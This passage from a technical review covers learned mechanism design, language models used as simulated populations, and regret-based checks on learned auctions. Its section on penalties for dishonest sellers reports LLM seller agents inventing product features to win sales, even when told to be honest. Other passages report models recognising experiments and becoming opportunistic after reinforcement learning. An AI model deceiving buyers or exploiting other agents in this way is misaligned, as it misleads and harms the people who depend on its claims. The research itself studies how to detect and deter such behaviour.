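The derivation assumes that an agent's policy stays fixed for a given trait and mechanism. This does not hold in the tax experiment, where the agents keep learning while the planner learns. Suppose type B workers gradually learn that the bonus is worth having, and their acceptance rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9. After two acceptances, a tracker still using the old rate would assign a 90% probability to type A, when the correct probability is now 50%. SWM-AP retrains its tracker in every cycle, so it can follow slow changes, though the tracker will lag if it trains on a mixture of old and new play. The tax result is evidence that the method tolerates some learning by the agents, but this tolerance does not follow from the lower bound.

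Even with fixed policies, the loss measures only the accuracy of predictions, so an accurate world model may still contain wrong estimates of the agents' traits. In the team experiment, the researchers later compared the estimated traits with the true ones and found that the tracker usually separated the agents' types but mixed some of them up. They attribute these errors to "modeling shortcuts". Late in an episode, an agent's recent movements are enough to predict its next one, so inferring its type does little to improve the prediction. When they trained the tracker only on the opening states, where fixed starting positions give few clues about the randomly assigned types, it separated the types better.

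Errors in inferred traits may do no harm until the principal changes the mechanism. Suppose there is also a type C, whose members accept the full bonus with probability 0.9, like type A. If the principal halves the bonus, 70% of type A still accept but only 20% of type C do. As long as she has offered only the full bonus, no amount of data can separate the two types, and a tracker that merges them loses no accuracy. Its predictions become less accurate only when the policy switches to the smaller bonus to save money.

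None of the three experiments tests the policy on agents from outside its training population, and none tests incentive compatibility. The agents in the facility game follow fixed rules, so they could not disguise a preference even if doing so would benefit them. The results show that estimating traits can speed up learning when the agents resemble those in training, but not whether the mechanism still aligns individual and collective interests when they don't.

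### A manager who meets new workers

An earlier method, *M³RL* (Shu and Tian, 2018), did face unfamiliar agents. It trained a manager to offer contracts to workers whose skills and preferences the manager could not see. Each contract names a goal, such as collecting stone, and a bonus for achieving it. A worker adds any bonus for a goal to how much it already likes that goal, then pursues the goal with the highest total. It does not consider whether it has the skill to achieve the goal, so it may sign a contract it cannot fulfil.

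In one of the games, the manager earns 3 for each resource collected under a contract and can offer a bonus of 1 or 2. A worker who likes collecting wood gets a value of 1 from it and nothing from collecting stone. A bonus of 1 for stone leaves this worker indifferent between the two, while a bonus of 2 makes stone the better choice and leaves the manager with 1. The manager does better by paying 1 for wood and keeping 2, but only if the worker can collect wood, since otherwise the contract produces nothing.

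The manager cannot tell from a missed delivery alone whether the worker was unable or unwilling to make it. M³RL keeps a performance history for each worker, a table of how often the worker has achieved each goal at each bonus within a given time. After each contract, the matching entry moves a tenth of the way towards 1 for a success or towards 0 for a failure. A network called the mind tracker combines this history with the worker's movements in the current episode, and learns by predicting the worker's next action. A worker who walks to the stone but fails to dig it out lacks the skill, while one who heads for the wood instead needs a larger bonus.

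The manager also has to experiment. Ordinary exploration occasionally changes a decision at random, which may end a contract before the worker has had time to finish. Shu and Tian instead gave each worker a 10% chance of receiving a random goal at the start of an episode and keeping it until the end, which makes a failure much better evidence that the worker lacks the skill.

Shu and Tian trained the manager on a population of 40 workers, with four or eight present at a time, and tested it with new workers. In one test, they replaced three quarters of the team every 2,000 episodes. The manager soon did nearly as well as a version that knew every worker's true skills and preferences. A manager with ordinary exploration never reached a comparable level after such changes, although it had done about as well as the first manager with a fixed population.

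Adding walls to the map reduced rewards most when workers' preferences changed at random from one episode to the next. In that setting, the performance history doesn't reveal preferences, so the manager has to infer them from workers' movements, which are harder to interpret when walls force detours. Making up to about 20% of the workers' actions random did little damage.

These tests are stronger than SWM-AP's, but the new workers still followed the same programmed rules as the old ones. Shu and Tian also used workers that had learned their behaviour by reinforcement learning, but they trained a manager from scratch on those workers instead of transferring one trained on rule-following workers. The manager learned more slowly because these workers were less predictable, but it eventually did about as well. M³RL also has to recognise each worker from one episode to the next, whereas SWM-AP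 estimates traits afresh within an episode.

### Utilities that fit the observed choices

Economists have an older approach to hidden preferences, called revealed preference. It asks whether any utility function could explain a set of choices, without assuming a particular form for it. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, use this idea to adjust a mechanism when the designer sees only what agents do. The designer holds the mechanism fixed, varies the limits on each agent's actions, and records the choices under each set of limits. For each agent, a linear program then looks for numbers u and positive numbers λ such that

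u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × g(s, t)

for every pair of trials, s and t. Here u(s) is the utility of what the agent chose in trial s, and g(s, t) is the amount by which that choice would have exceeded the limit in trial t. If the choice was within the limit in trial t and the agent passed it over, its utility cannot be higher than that of the choice the agent made instead.

Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that if such numbers exist for all agents, there are utilities under which the observed choices maximise the group's total. If no such numbers exist, the "Pareto gap" is the smallest relaxation of the inequalities that would make them solvable. The algorithm tries two slightly different mechanisms, measures the gap for each, and moves towards the one with the smaller gap. Under the paper's assumptions, this search converges to a mechanism with the smallest possible gap. The proof does not cover agents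 who plan around future changes to the mechanism.

A gap of zero does not show that the outcome is best for the group, because the utilities that the program finds need not be the agents' real ones. In the public goods game under equal sharing, for example, selfish players keep all their coins, however many the designer gives them at the start. These choices fit a utility that counts only the coins a player holds back, and under that utility, contributing nothing is also best for the group. The gap is therefore zero, but four players who start with 10 coins each end with 40 in total when they could have had 64. The test does not detect this loss because each agent's inequalities involve only that agent's own choices, which leaves out the harm that one player does to another.

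The simulation results are more favourable. In one simulation, four communication firms share radio spectrum, and a regulator sets prices that depend on congestion. As the algorithm reduced the gap over 1,000 updates, the firms' true total welfare, which the algorithm had no access to, rose. In the other, three firms pollute a river with two monitoring stations, and the gap reached zero within 30 updates in all 200 runs. This second result is only about the gap, so it does not show whether the firms' true welfare was at its maximum.

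Finding the agents' real utilities takes stronger assumptions, such as those Kusaka and colleagues made to identify a follower's reward. The principal can identify traits from behaviour only to the extent that it has tried mechanisms under which agents with different traits choose differently, and can rule out other explanations for the difference.

### Households in survey data

Where records about individuals exist, a builder can use them instead of inferring traits. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, trained behavioural clones of American households on the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews the same households several times. All the simulated households share one network for consumption and one for working hours. They behave differently because each network receives the household's own characteristics, recent changes in its circumstances, and its consumption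 or working hours at an earlier interview. Each network predicts only the change since that interview. Firms, banks and markets follow equations from economic theory, with parameters fitted to national statistics.

The researchers trained the clones on data from 2014 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2020 to 2024. The predicted and observed distributions overlapped by 94.9% for consumption and 78.0% for working hours. The clones predicted too few people without work. In the survey, 24.1% of respondents reported zero hours, but only 7.0% of the predictions were at or below zero.

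A model can achieve a high overlap and still be wrong about individual households. Suppose half of all households raise their spending by $100 and the other half cut it by $100. A model that swaps the two halves will match the distribution perfectly and be wrong about every household. Mi and colleagues therefore also report the typical error for each household, divided by the standard deviation of the quantity, so that always predicting the average would score 1. The error was 0.55 for the level of consumption, where knowing the household's past spending helps, 0.88 for the change in consumption, and 0.94 for the change in working hours. The clones thus explained about 22% of the variance in consumption changes and 11% of the variance in hours changes. A household's past spending reflects lasting traits such as thrift, but it is a much weaker guide to how strongly the household will react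 to something new.

Policy design depends on those reactions. In one experiment, a language model chose taxes to raise GDP, either directly or after testing candidate policies in the simulated economy. With the simulator, it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89% higher than when it chose directly. Mi and colleagues measured this gain in the same simulator the language model had used for planning, with the households' learned behaviour held fixed. The gain came mainly from a 13.29% rise in total working hours, the household response that the clones predict least accurately.

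## Using language models as the simulated population

Behavioural clones need recordings of people playing similar games, but for many sets of rules no such recordings exist. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, has already learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people. A builder can describe a person and a set of rules in a prompt, ask what that person would do, and use the answer as the agent's action.

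Language models also increasingly act as sellers, negotiators and applicants on behalf of people or firms. A principal who governs such agents can simulate them with the same models and prompts, so the simulation stays close to reality until someone changes a prompt or a model. If the participants are people, the principal has to show that the model responds to rules as they do.

### The LLM Economist

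Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, returned to the problem of designing an income tax, with language models in every role. A small open model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, played both the planner and 100 workers. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Each worker draws a fixed skill, which acts as a wage, from a distribution fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 survey of incomes.
2. Each worker also gets a persona with an age, a job and an opinion about taxes. One is a 32-year-old startup founder who works over 60 hours a week and resents high taxes.
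3. At every step, the worker reads its income, its tax and its recent history, and replies with a number of weekly hours between 0 and 100. The simulation taxes the resulting income and shares the revenue equally.
4. After 128 steps, which make up a tax year, the planner reads a summary of incomes and payoffs and the best tax schedule so far. It replies with a change of up to 20 percentage points in each of the seven US federal brackets.
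5. The workers adapt to the new rates for another year.

The models' weights never change, so all the learning happens in the prompts. These include instructions for the planner to try varied rates early and settle on the best ones later. A worker's prompt may include feedback that cutting its hours lowered its payoff and that it should work more. As in the AI Economist, the planner does badly if it changes tax rates before the workers have adapted. With tax years of 8 steps, it reached 62% of the best known welfare, compared with 90% for years of 128 steps.

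The personas have limited influence on workers' payoffs. A worker's payoff comes from a standard formula that rises with after-tax income and falls with hours, so the builder still decides how much people dislike work. In the main experiment, the model also judges whether the persona is satisfied with its taxes, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount. For example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 said he was satisfied because he kept 68% of his next dollar, above his target of 65%.

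Measured welfare was 93% higher under the planner's final schedule than under the 2024 US rates, and 114% higher under a schedule that Karten and colleagues label "Saez". However, they found the "Saez" schedule by trying small changes to the planner's own schedule and keeping the best, so it could hardly do worse than the planner's. In a simpler test, with three brackets and no judgements of satisfaction, they applied the Saez formula properly, and it again did better than the planner. They say in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions, but it did worse in both comparisons.

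The 93% gain is also hard to interpret. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a tax one bracket away from what a persona wanted would halve the worker's payoff. A schedule that satisfied every such worker would therefore double those workers' payoffs without anyone earning more. Much of the gain may come from matching opinions that a language model wrote. The welfare measure is also distorted because it divides each worker's payoff by that worker's current pre-tax income. If a worker's income falls from 1,000 to 500 and the payoff falls from 500 to 300, the worker is worse off, but the contribution to welfare rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

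In one variant, the workers elected a planner every year. With three workers, two of them kept electing each other, and the third got a payoff about 25% lower. The simulation can evidently produce the exploitation of a minority that critics of majority rule worry about.

Karten and colleagues did not test the taxes on people or compare the simulated workers' responses with those of real taxpayers. When they tried other models, GPT-4o reached 98% of maximum welfare, compared with 90% for Llama. This comparison measures how well a model optimises, and a model that optimises better may imitate taxpayers less accurately.

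### How well language models reproduce human experiments

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent check on language models as stand-ins for people. They rebuilt 12 published experiments in psychology and economics as text and gave them to ten models, with 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and prompt style. They scored 45 findings, all supported by later studies of people.

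Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Where the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect, and they were more often too large than too small. So perhaps a quarter of the results had both the right direction and roughly the right size. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may do better.

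People tend to choose a sure outcome when the options are described as gains, and to gamble when the same options are described as losses, but the models often chose the sure outcome in both cases. A principal trained on them could conclude that it doesn't matter whether it calls a payment a bonus or the absence of a fine.

Better prompts helped only a little. Liu, Shang and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how often the simulation and the human study reached the same conclusion. Telling the model to act as a human participant did not raise the score on average. Adding an age, a gender and an occupation raised it by 0.034, and also adding a life story improved agreement on 15 findings and worsened it on 11. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports better results with personas. With them, the simulation correctly classified the human result in all three tasks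 tested, while without them it found an effect in one task where people showed none. Three tasks are too few to outweigh 45 findings, but they suggest that personas can help with particular problems.

In *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) review earlier tests and report that models are less averse to losses than people and discount future rewards more heavily. Both errors would distort a learned mechanism. Suppose cheating gains 8 coins, cheaters are always fined, and people feel a lost coin twice as strongly as a gained one. A fine of just over 4 coins would deter people. Simulated agents that weigh gains and losses equally would need a fine of just over 8, so the principal would set fines about twice as high as necessary, and people fined by mistake would lose the extra coins.

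Discounting has a similar effect on rewards. Suppose a coin next month is worth 0.9 of a coin today to a person but only 0.5 to a simulated agent. To get 9 coins today, the principal has to offer the person just over 10 next month and the simulated agent just over 18.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a model may recognise the experiment and adapt its answers. Human participants may do the same, so researchers usually hide a study's purpose from them.

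### The evidence in favour

The strongest results on the other side come from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies appeared, so it could not have memorized those results. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, and human forecasters did no better.

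This conflicts less with the findings of Liu, Shang and colleagues than it seems to, because the correlation would still be perfect if every simulated effect were three times too large. A high correlation means that the model can predict which of several messages will affect people most, which helps in choosing among them. To set a tax rate or a fine, the principal also needs to know how large the effect will be. Survey experiments also mostly ask people to read something and answer questions, whereas agents under a tax have money at stake and years to learn.

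Builders can use real-world data to correct the size of the simulated responses. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates moved during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each of ten personas, a language model estimated the probability of activities such as going to work or shopping from the date and an index of how strict the restrictions were. A separate straight-line formula for each of six categories, fitted to a year of Google's mobility data, converted the average probability into a predicted change in visits.

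The correction was essential because it cut the average prediction error from 78.3 to 25.8. A standard statistical method had an average error of 32.5 on the same later dates, about a quarter more than the simulation's. But the simulation was worse in three of the six categories, and all of its advantage came from workplaces, where the statistical method did exceptionally badly. Over the other five categories, the simulation's average error was 29.4, compared with 24.9 for the statistical method.

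Koaik and colleagues also simulated restrictions that the government never imposed. The simulation predicted that 73% of people would stay at home under looser rules, compared with 93% under the actual ones. That is plausible, but there are no data to check it against. Strict rules also tend to coincide with high infection rates, so a formula fitted to such data may include the effect of fear of the disease in its estimate of the rules' effect. Koaik and colleagues accept that their data do not identify causal effects.

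### Why matching averages is not enough

A simulation can reproduce current behaviour exactly and still mislead a principal who changes the rules. Suppose workers earn 20 coins an hour and work 40 hours a week when the tax rate is 20%. In one simulation, they work 40 hours out of habit at any tax rate, while in another they work one hour less for every percentage point above 20%.

| Tax rate | Hours, habitual workers | Tax per worker | Hours, responsive workers | Tax per worker |
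|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 160 | 40 | 160 |
| 30% | 40 | 240 | 30 | 180 |
| 40% | 40 | 320 | 20 | 160 |

Both simulations perfectly fit records from years with a 20% tax, no matter how many people the records cover. A principal that wants revenue would raise the rate to 40% or more if it used the first simulation, but would stop at 30% if it used the second. Only data on what happened when the rate changed can distinguish the two simulations.

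Karten and colleagues' check on their population has this weakness. They show that the skills they drew reproduce the distribution of American incomes at 40 hours a week, but this doesn't show how many hours people would work under another tax.

A predictor can even get the direction of a response wrong. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) describes a test in which researchers raised the cost of one option by 10% and used a pretrained model to predict how many people would then choose it. In 4 of 14 scenarios, the model predicted an increase. A principal that tested thousands of rules on such a model would probably find and exploit such errors.

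*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise concludes that simulated respondents are sometimes accurate but unreliable as replacements for people, and focuses on other uses for their predictions. In mechanism design, an obvious use is to narrow thousands of rules to a few by simulation, then test those on people.

### Matching markets with language-model applicants

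When a mechanism's participants are themselves language models, testing it on language models tests it on the real population. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) does this for standard mechanisms that assign applicants to places, as in school admissions. These mechanisms were not trained, so the results concern how the agents behave under known rules.

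In deferred acceptance, the best-known of them, each applicant submits a ranking. The procedure applies to each applicant's first choice, which keeps its favourite applicant so far and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants move on to their next choice until none of them has a choice left. Ranking honestly is a dominant strategy for applicants. An adjusted version cancels applications that pushed someone else out without helping the applicant who made them. It gives applicants better places overall, but they can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

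Each simulated market had five applicants and five places. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, five sets of preferences, and three descriptions of the market, and ran 100 trials of every combination. All the agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easiest to find lies that benefit the liar. The researchers reused the instructions from an earlier experiment with people, and could compare the models with those people on two of the preference sets.

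| | Honest rankings, people | Honest rankings, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
| Adjusted version | about 70% | 87% |

The models were more honest than people under both mechanisms. People were more honest under the version that sometimes rewards lying, but the models were more honest under the other version. A designer who chose between these mechanisms based on the human results could make the wrong choice for a market of language models.

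The models did not always behave as the theory predicts. Honesty is also a dominant strategy under top trading cycles, but Gemini's agents were honest less often there than under the adjusted version, mostly between 70% and 90% of the time. GPT's agents were honest more often under top trading cycles. Efficiency and honesty were lower when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were identical.

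Hoshino and colleagues found that the models' reasoning sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy, though the prompts mentioned neither. The models may be honest partly because their training data covered the theory. It would not have covered a newly learned mechanism, so the models might not be honest under one.

### Penalties for dishonest sellers

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied online sellers run by language models. The sellers write product listings, compete for customers, and often invent features to win sales. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the added features were invented, even when the sellers were prompted to be honest. The platform cannot check the features. It sees only complaints, and about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

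The researchers derived a penalty by hand. Let r be a seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and D the rate of complaints. In each round, the platform lowers the reputation by

c × (1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075),

where c sets the overall severity. An honest seller with a complaint rate of 5% loses nothing because the rate is below 7.5%. A seller with a rate of 17.5% loses 0.1c if its reputation is zero and 0.46c if it is perfect. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

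The tests used four models and markets of 30 sellers built from real product catalogues. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, but only 91% of them under a strong penalty proportional to all complaints. The first penalty also protects buyers from a seller that keeps lying, because a seller with a poor reputation sells less.

With the penalty and a neutral note added to the prompt, however, the sellers invented about as much as they did without any penalty. Their behaviour changed only when the researchers replaced the neutral note with a reminder, shown after a fall in reputation, to watch reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have hurt them. With a memory that kept the lesson in the prompt, the invented share of added features fell by about 0.6 for two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

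Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. But they report that a version of the note shown in every round made sellers honest even when lying cost them nothing, so the note's wording may explain much of their honesty. The note also has to go into the seller's own prompt. A platform that hosts its sellers could put it there, but a firm that runs its own seller has no reason to accept it. The standard theory assumes that agents respond to a penalty once it makes lying unprofitable, but these agents also had to be told to think about the penalty.

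### A learned controller that chooses when to step in

Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a mechanism for language models, which often settle on a poor equilibrium when a game has several. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They each get 10 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Once both choose B, neither gains by switching alone. A mediator can help without changing the payoffs by sending both players a message that suggests A.

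In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller that decides when to intervene. Its only reward is the players' welfare, and it has no access to the models' internals. For social dilemmas, where an intervention may improve welfare several rounds later, they used PPO, which accounts for later rewards. For games in which each round's welfare is informative by itself, they used a simpler learner that considers only the current round.

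In classical two-player games, the PPO controller produced significantly higher welfare than either never intervening or always intervening. It intervened where the models had trouble coordinating and mostly didn't where they coordinated on their own. It did about as well as middling hand-written mediators, which need to be adjusted for each game. In a market where firms compete on price, the simpler controller matched the hand-written rules and learned not to intervene when the firms already behaved well.

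The controller beat the best hand-written mediator when the players' prompts most closely matched those it had trained on, but it generalised poorly to players with other prompts. This is a serious weakness for a mechanism that governs other companies' agents, since their owners can rewrite the prompts at any time. Liu, Riemer and colleagues propose training controllers that take the prompt into account, but the principal would then need to know the prompt.

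### When owners change the models

The mechanism may also give owners a reason to replace their models. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) treats this choice as a game. In each round, every owner picks a model from a portfolio, the models play, and the owners use the results to choose again. A principal that trains on today's mix of models may therefore change the mix by announcing its rules. For example, Claude Fable 5 nearly always paid for Malenfant's safety checks itself, so a mechanism trained on it could offer almost nothing for checks and still get them. This could last until owners noticed that a more selfish model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, earned more and switched to it.

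Further training can have the same effect even if the model isn't replaced. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that initially cooperative language models become opportunistic after reinforcement learning on their own rewards, and can then exploit even advanced commercial models. A training method that accounts for how the other players learn produced agents that cooperated more and were harder to exploit, but a principal cannot require other companies to use it.

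When a new version of a language-model agent appears, the principal can rerun thousands of simulated games with it before admitting it, at a small fraction of the cost of a human trial. Hoshino and colleagues' results suggest varying the description of the market as well as the model, since a change of wording alone made the applicants GPT simulated less honest.

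## Checking whether truthful reporting is in each agent's interest

When a mechanism asks agents for reports, its builder can check the incentives without predicting anyone's behaviour. For a given true trait, the builder compares an agent's payoff from reporting it with the payoff from every possible lie. If no lie gives a higher payoff, a self-interested agent has no reason to lie, whether it is a person, a firm or a language model. The builder still has to assume what agents want, but not how they learn or reason.

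A mechanism that rewards lying benefits the agents who are best at it. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of school assignment in Boston, where some parents gamed the system by misreporting their preferences and others did not. The city replaced that system with one in which lying gave no advantage.

### Regret

An agent's regret is the most it could gain by misreporting instead of telling the truth. Let θ again be its true trait, θ′ any report it might make, r the others' reports, o the outcome and u the agent's payoff. Then

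regret(θ, r) = [max over θ′ of u(o(θ′, r), θ)] − u(o(θ, r), θ).

Regret is never negative, because θ′ can be the truthful report. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible exactly when regret is zero for every agent, every θ and every r.

Take two bidders whose values for an item are uniform between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, a bidder with value v who bids v gains nothing even by winning. If the rival bids a lower amount, w, the bidder could win with a bid just above w and gain almost v − w. With a value of 0.8 and a rival bid of 0.5, the regret is 0.3. If the rival bids more than v, no bid makes a profit and the regret is zero. Averaging over w gives v²/2, and averaging that over v gives an expected regret of

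∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6.

In a second-price auction, regret is zero for every pair of values, so its average is zero too.

In this calculation, the bidder sees the rival's bid before choosing a lie, which few real bidders can do. A bidder who knows only that the rival is truthful and has a uniform value does best by bidding v/2. That bid wins with probability v/2 and earns v/2 when it wins, so the expected gain over truthful bidding is v²/4, which averages 1/12 over all values. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if this second kind of gain is always zero. Most research on learned auctions uses the stricter measure, in which the liar knows the other bids.

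### A training penalty on regret

RegretNet, the system in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, uses regret to train an auction made up of two neural networks, which both take all the bids as input. One network gives each bidder a probability of winning each item, and the probabilities for an item add up to at most 1. The other sets the payments. Each bidder pays a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the value of its expected winnings, as measured by its own bid. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than its winnings are worth. The design guarantees both properties, but truthfulness has to come from training.

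In the 2019 version, training works on batches of 128 value profiles, each of which lists every bidder's value for every item:

1. For each bidder in each profile, the software starts from a false bid and takes 25 steps in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff.
2. It estimates regret as the payoff from the resulting lie minus the payoff from the truth.
3. It adjusts both networks to reduce the loss, −revenue + Σ λᵢ × regretᵢ + (ρ/2) × (Σ regretᵢ)².
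4. Every 100 batches, it raises each λᵢ by ρ × regretᵢ.

This procedure is called the augmented Lagrangian method. The multiplier λᵢ is a weight on bidder i's regret, and it keeps rising until the regret is gone. Suppose regret is zero and a change in the payments would raise revenue by 0.01 and the regret of each of two bidders by 0.002. The change reduces the loss when both multipliers are 1, because the penalty grows by only about 0.004, but increases the loss when both are 5, because the penalty then grows by about 0.02. According to *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), the starting multipliers, ρ and the rate at which ρ grows together determine how much regret remains in the finished auction in exchange for revenue.

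For one bidder and two items with uniform values, economists know the best truthful auction, which earns 0.550 on average. RegretNet earned 0.554, with an average regret below 0.001. No truthful auction can earn more than 0.550, so the extra 0.004 must come from the small remaining incentive to lie. With two bidders and two items, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from two older truthful families and 0.833 for the best auctions that sell each item separately. Training took less than 13 hours even for five bidders and ten items.

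The penalty method works for many kinds of auction and takes a moderate amount of computation. Rahme notes that it needs many samples, that its auctions do not carry over to new settings, and that training is difficult. His alternative, ALGNet, adds a second network that produces the false reports, and the auctioneer and misreporter networks are trained against each other.

### Why a low reported regret can mislead

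An average regret of 0.01 may mean that every bidder could gain 0.01 by lying, which is perhaps not worth the trouble. It may also mean that 1% of bidders could gain 1, the highest value a bidder can place on an item, while the rest could gain nothing. Curry and colleagues found a milder version of this second pattern in auctions with two bidders and two items. Average regret was between 0.01 and 0.02, but regret was about 0.1 in a few cases.

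The reported average may also be too low, because the search for the best lie can stop at a worse one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that how thoroughly researchers searched varied widely. RegretNet's test tried 1,000 random starting lies for each bidder and improved each one over 2,000 steps. The test for RegretFormer, the system in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, used a single starting lie and 1,000 steps.

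In their own test, You and colleagues first try 1,000 possible bids on each item separately, keeping the bidder's other bids honest. They then use the best single-item lies as starting points for a search over all items together. The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items.

| System | Regret in the original test | Regret in the new test | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
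| ALGNet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's regret was about 70 times higher than reported. The ten items are worth at most 7.5 on average to the three bidders combined, so if they bid honestly and pay 6.18, they share a surplus of at most 1.32. A gain of 0.37 from lying is large by comparison. The revenue figure also assumes honest bids, so it is a poor guide to what the seller would earn if bidders discovered how to gain by lying.

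ALGNet's original regret estimate was provably too low, since a bidder could gain 0.0022 by changing the bid on just one item. A thorough random search would have exposed the error, but it took 217 hours for five bidders and ten items. The new test reached the same estimate as that search in 1.2 hours. It still gives only a lower limit on regret, because a bidder might gain more from a lie the test didn't find.

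Revenue provides an independent check on truthfulness. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* calculates upper limits on what any truthful auction can earn, so an auction that exceeds the limit must sometimes reward lying. In one example, two bidders each value each of two items at 3 with probability 0.3 or 4 with probability 0.7. RegretNet earned 7.502, more than the 7.477 earned by the best truthful auction, with a measured regret of about 0.005.

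### Proving how much a lie can gain

Instead of only searching for a good lie, Curry and colleagues used a solver to find the most profitable lie for one bidder and prove that no other lie earns more. They represented the network exactly as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit in the network either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a variable set to 0 or 1 can represent its state. The researchers first had to replace RegretNet's smooth output functions with ones made of straight segments.

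On average, the usual search had found only about 60% to 80% of the true regret. With two bidders, the proofs took 2 to 17 seconds per case for two items, but 161 seconds for three. At that rate, certifying one bidder's regret in 1,000 cases takes about 45 hours. Extra items make the proofs slower because they give each bidder more ways to lie, whereas extra bidders do not. With three bidders and two items, a proof took only 5 seconds.

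Each proof covers one bidder at one set of values, so regret could still be higher at values nobody has tested. The modified networks also had more regret than the original RegretNet, and Curry and colleagues could not tell whether the new structure or the training settings caused the increase.

### Menus that a bidder's own report cannot change

A builder can avoid the search for lies by using a design in which lying never helps. For a single item, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives the standard conditions. A higher bid must never reduce the bidder's chance of winning, and a winner must pay the lowest bid that would still have won. A network only has to learn the rule for choosing the winner, because that rule determines the payments.

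Approximations can weaken this guarantee. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) uses payments of this kind, but its allocation rule follows the recipe only approximately, and it computes the payments numerically. In its tests, which fixed the rival's bid at 0.3, relative regret was not zero but stayed below 4% at every value tried.

With several items, no equally simple recipe exists, but a menu can make truthful reporting optimal. The mechanism offers each bidder a list of bundles with prices and picks the option that is best for the bidder according to its report. The list may depend on the other bidders' reports but never on the bidder's own, so a lie cannot get the bidder a better option. For example, the second-price auction offers each bidder a choice between buying the item at the highest rival bid and getting nothing. Every dominant-strategy mechanism has an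 equivalent menu form, so restricting the search to menus excludes none of them in principle.

Two bidders may choose the same item from their menus. Suppose Ann chooses item A. Ben values A at 0.7 and B at 0.6, and can buy A for 0.6, B for 0.4 or both for 0.8. He would gain 0.5 from buying both and 0.2 from buying B alone, so he would buy both and A would be sold twice. Raising the price of the pair to 1.15 makes B alone his best choice. The new price must not depend on what Ben reports, because he could then change it by lying.

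*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) automates this repair. Its network learns menus for all bidders, with a penalty for selling an item twice. After training, integer programs adjust the prices slightly at a grid of possible values, so that each bidder prefers, by a safety margin, an option that doesn't sell an item already going to someone else. The researchers calculate how fast the menus change between grid points and set the margin large enough to cover the values in between. This makes the auction exactly truthful over the whole range of values.

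The table compares average revenue when all values are uniform between 0 and 1. An affine maximiser gives each bidder a fixed weight and each outcome a fixed bonus, then picks the outcome with the highest weighted total. It is truthful for any weights and bonuses, but many auctions do not have this form. The last column shows the higher of the revenues from RegretNet and RegretFormer, and it is the only column whose auctions are not exactly truthful.

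| Bidders, items | Separate second-price auctions | Learned affine maximiser | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.667 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2, 5 | 1.667 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3, 3 | 1.499 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
| 3, 5 | 2.500 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 |

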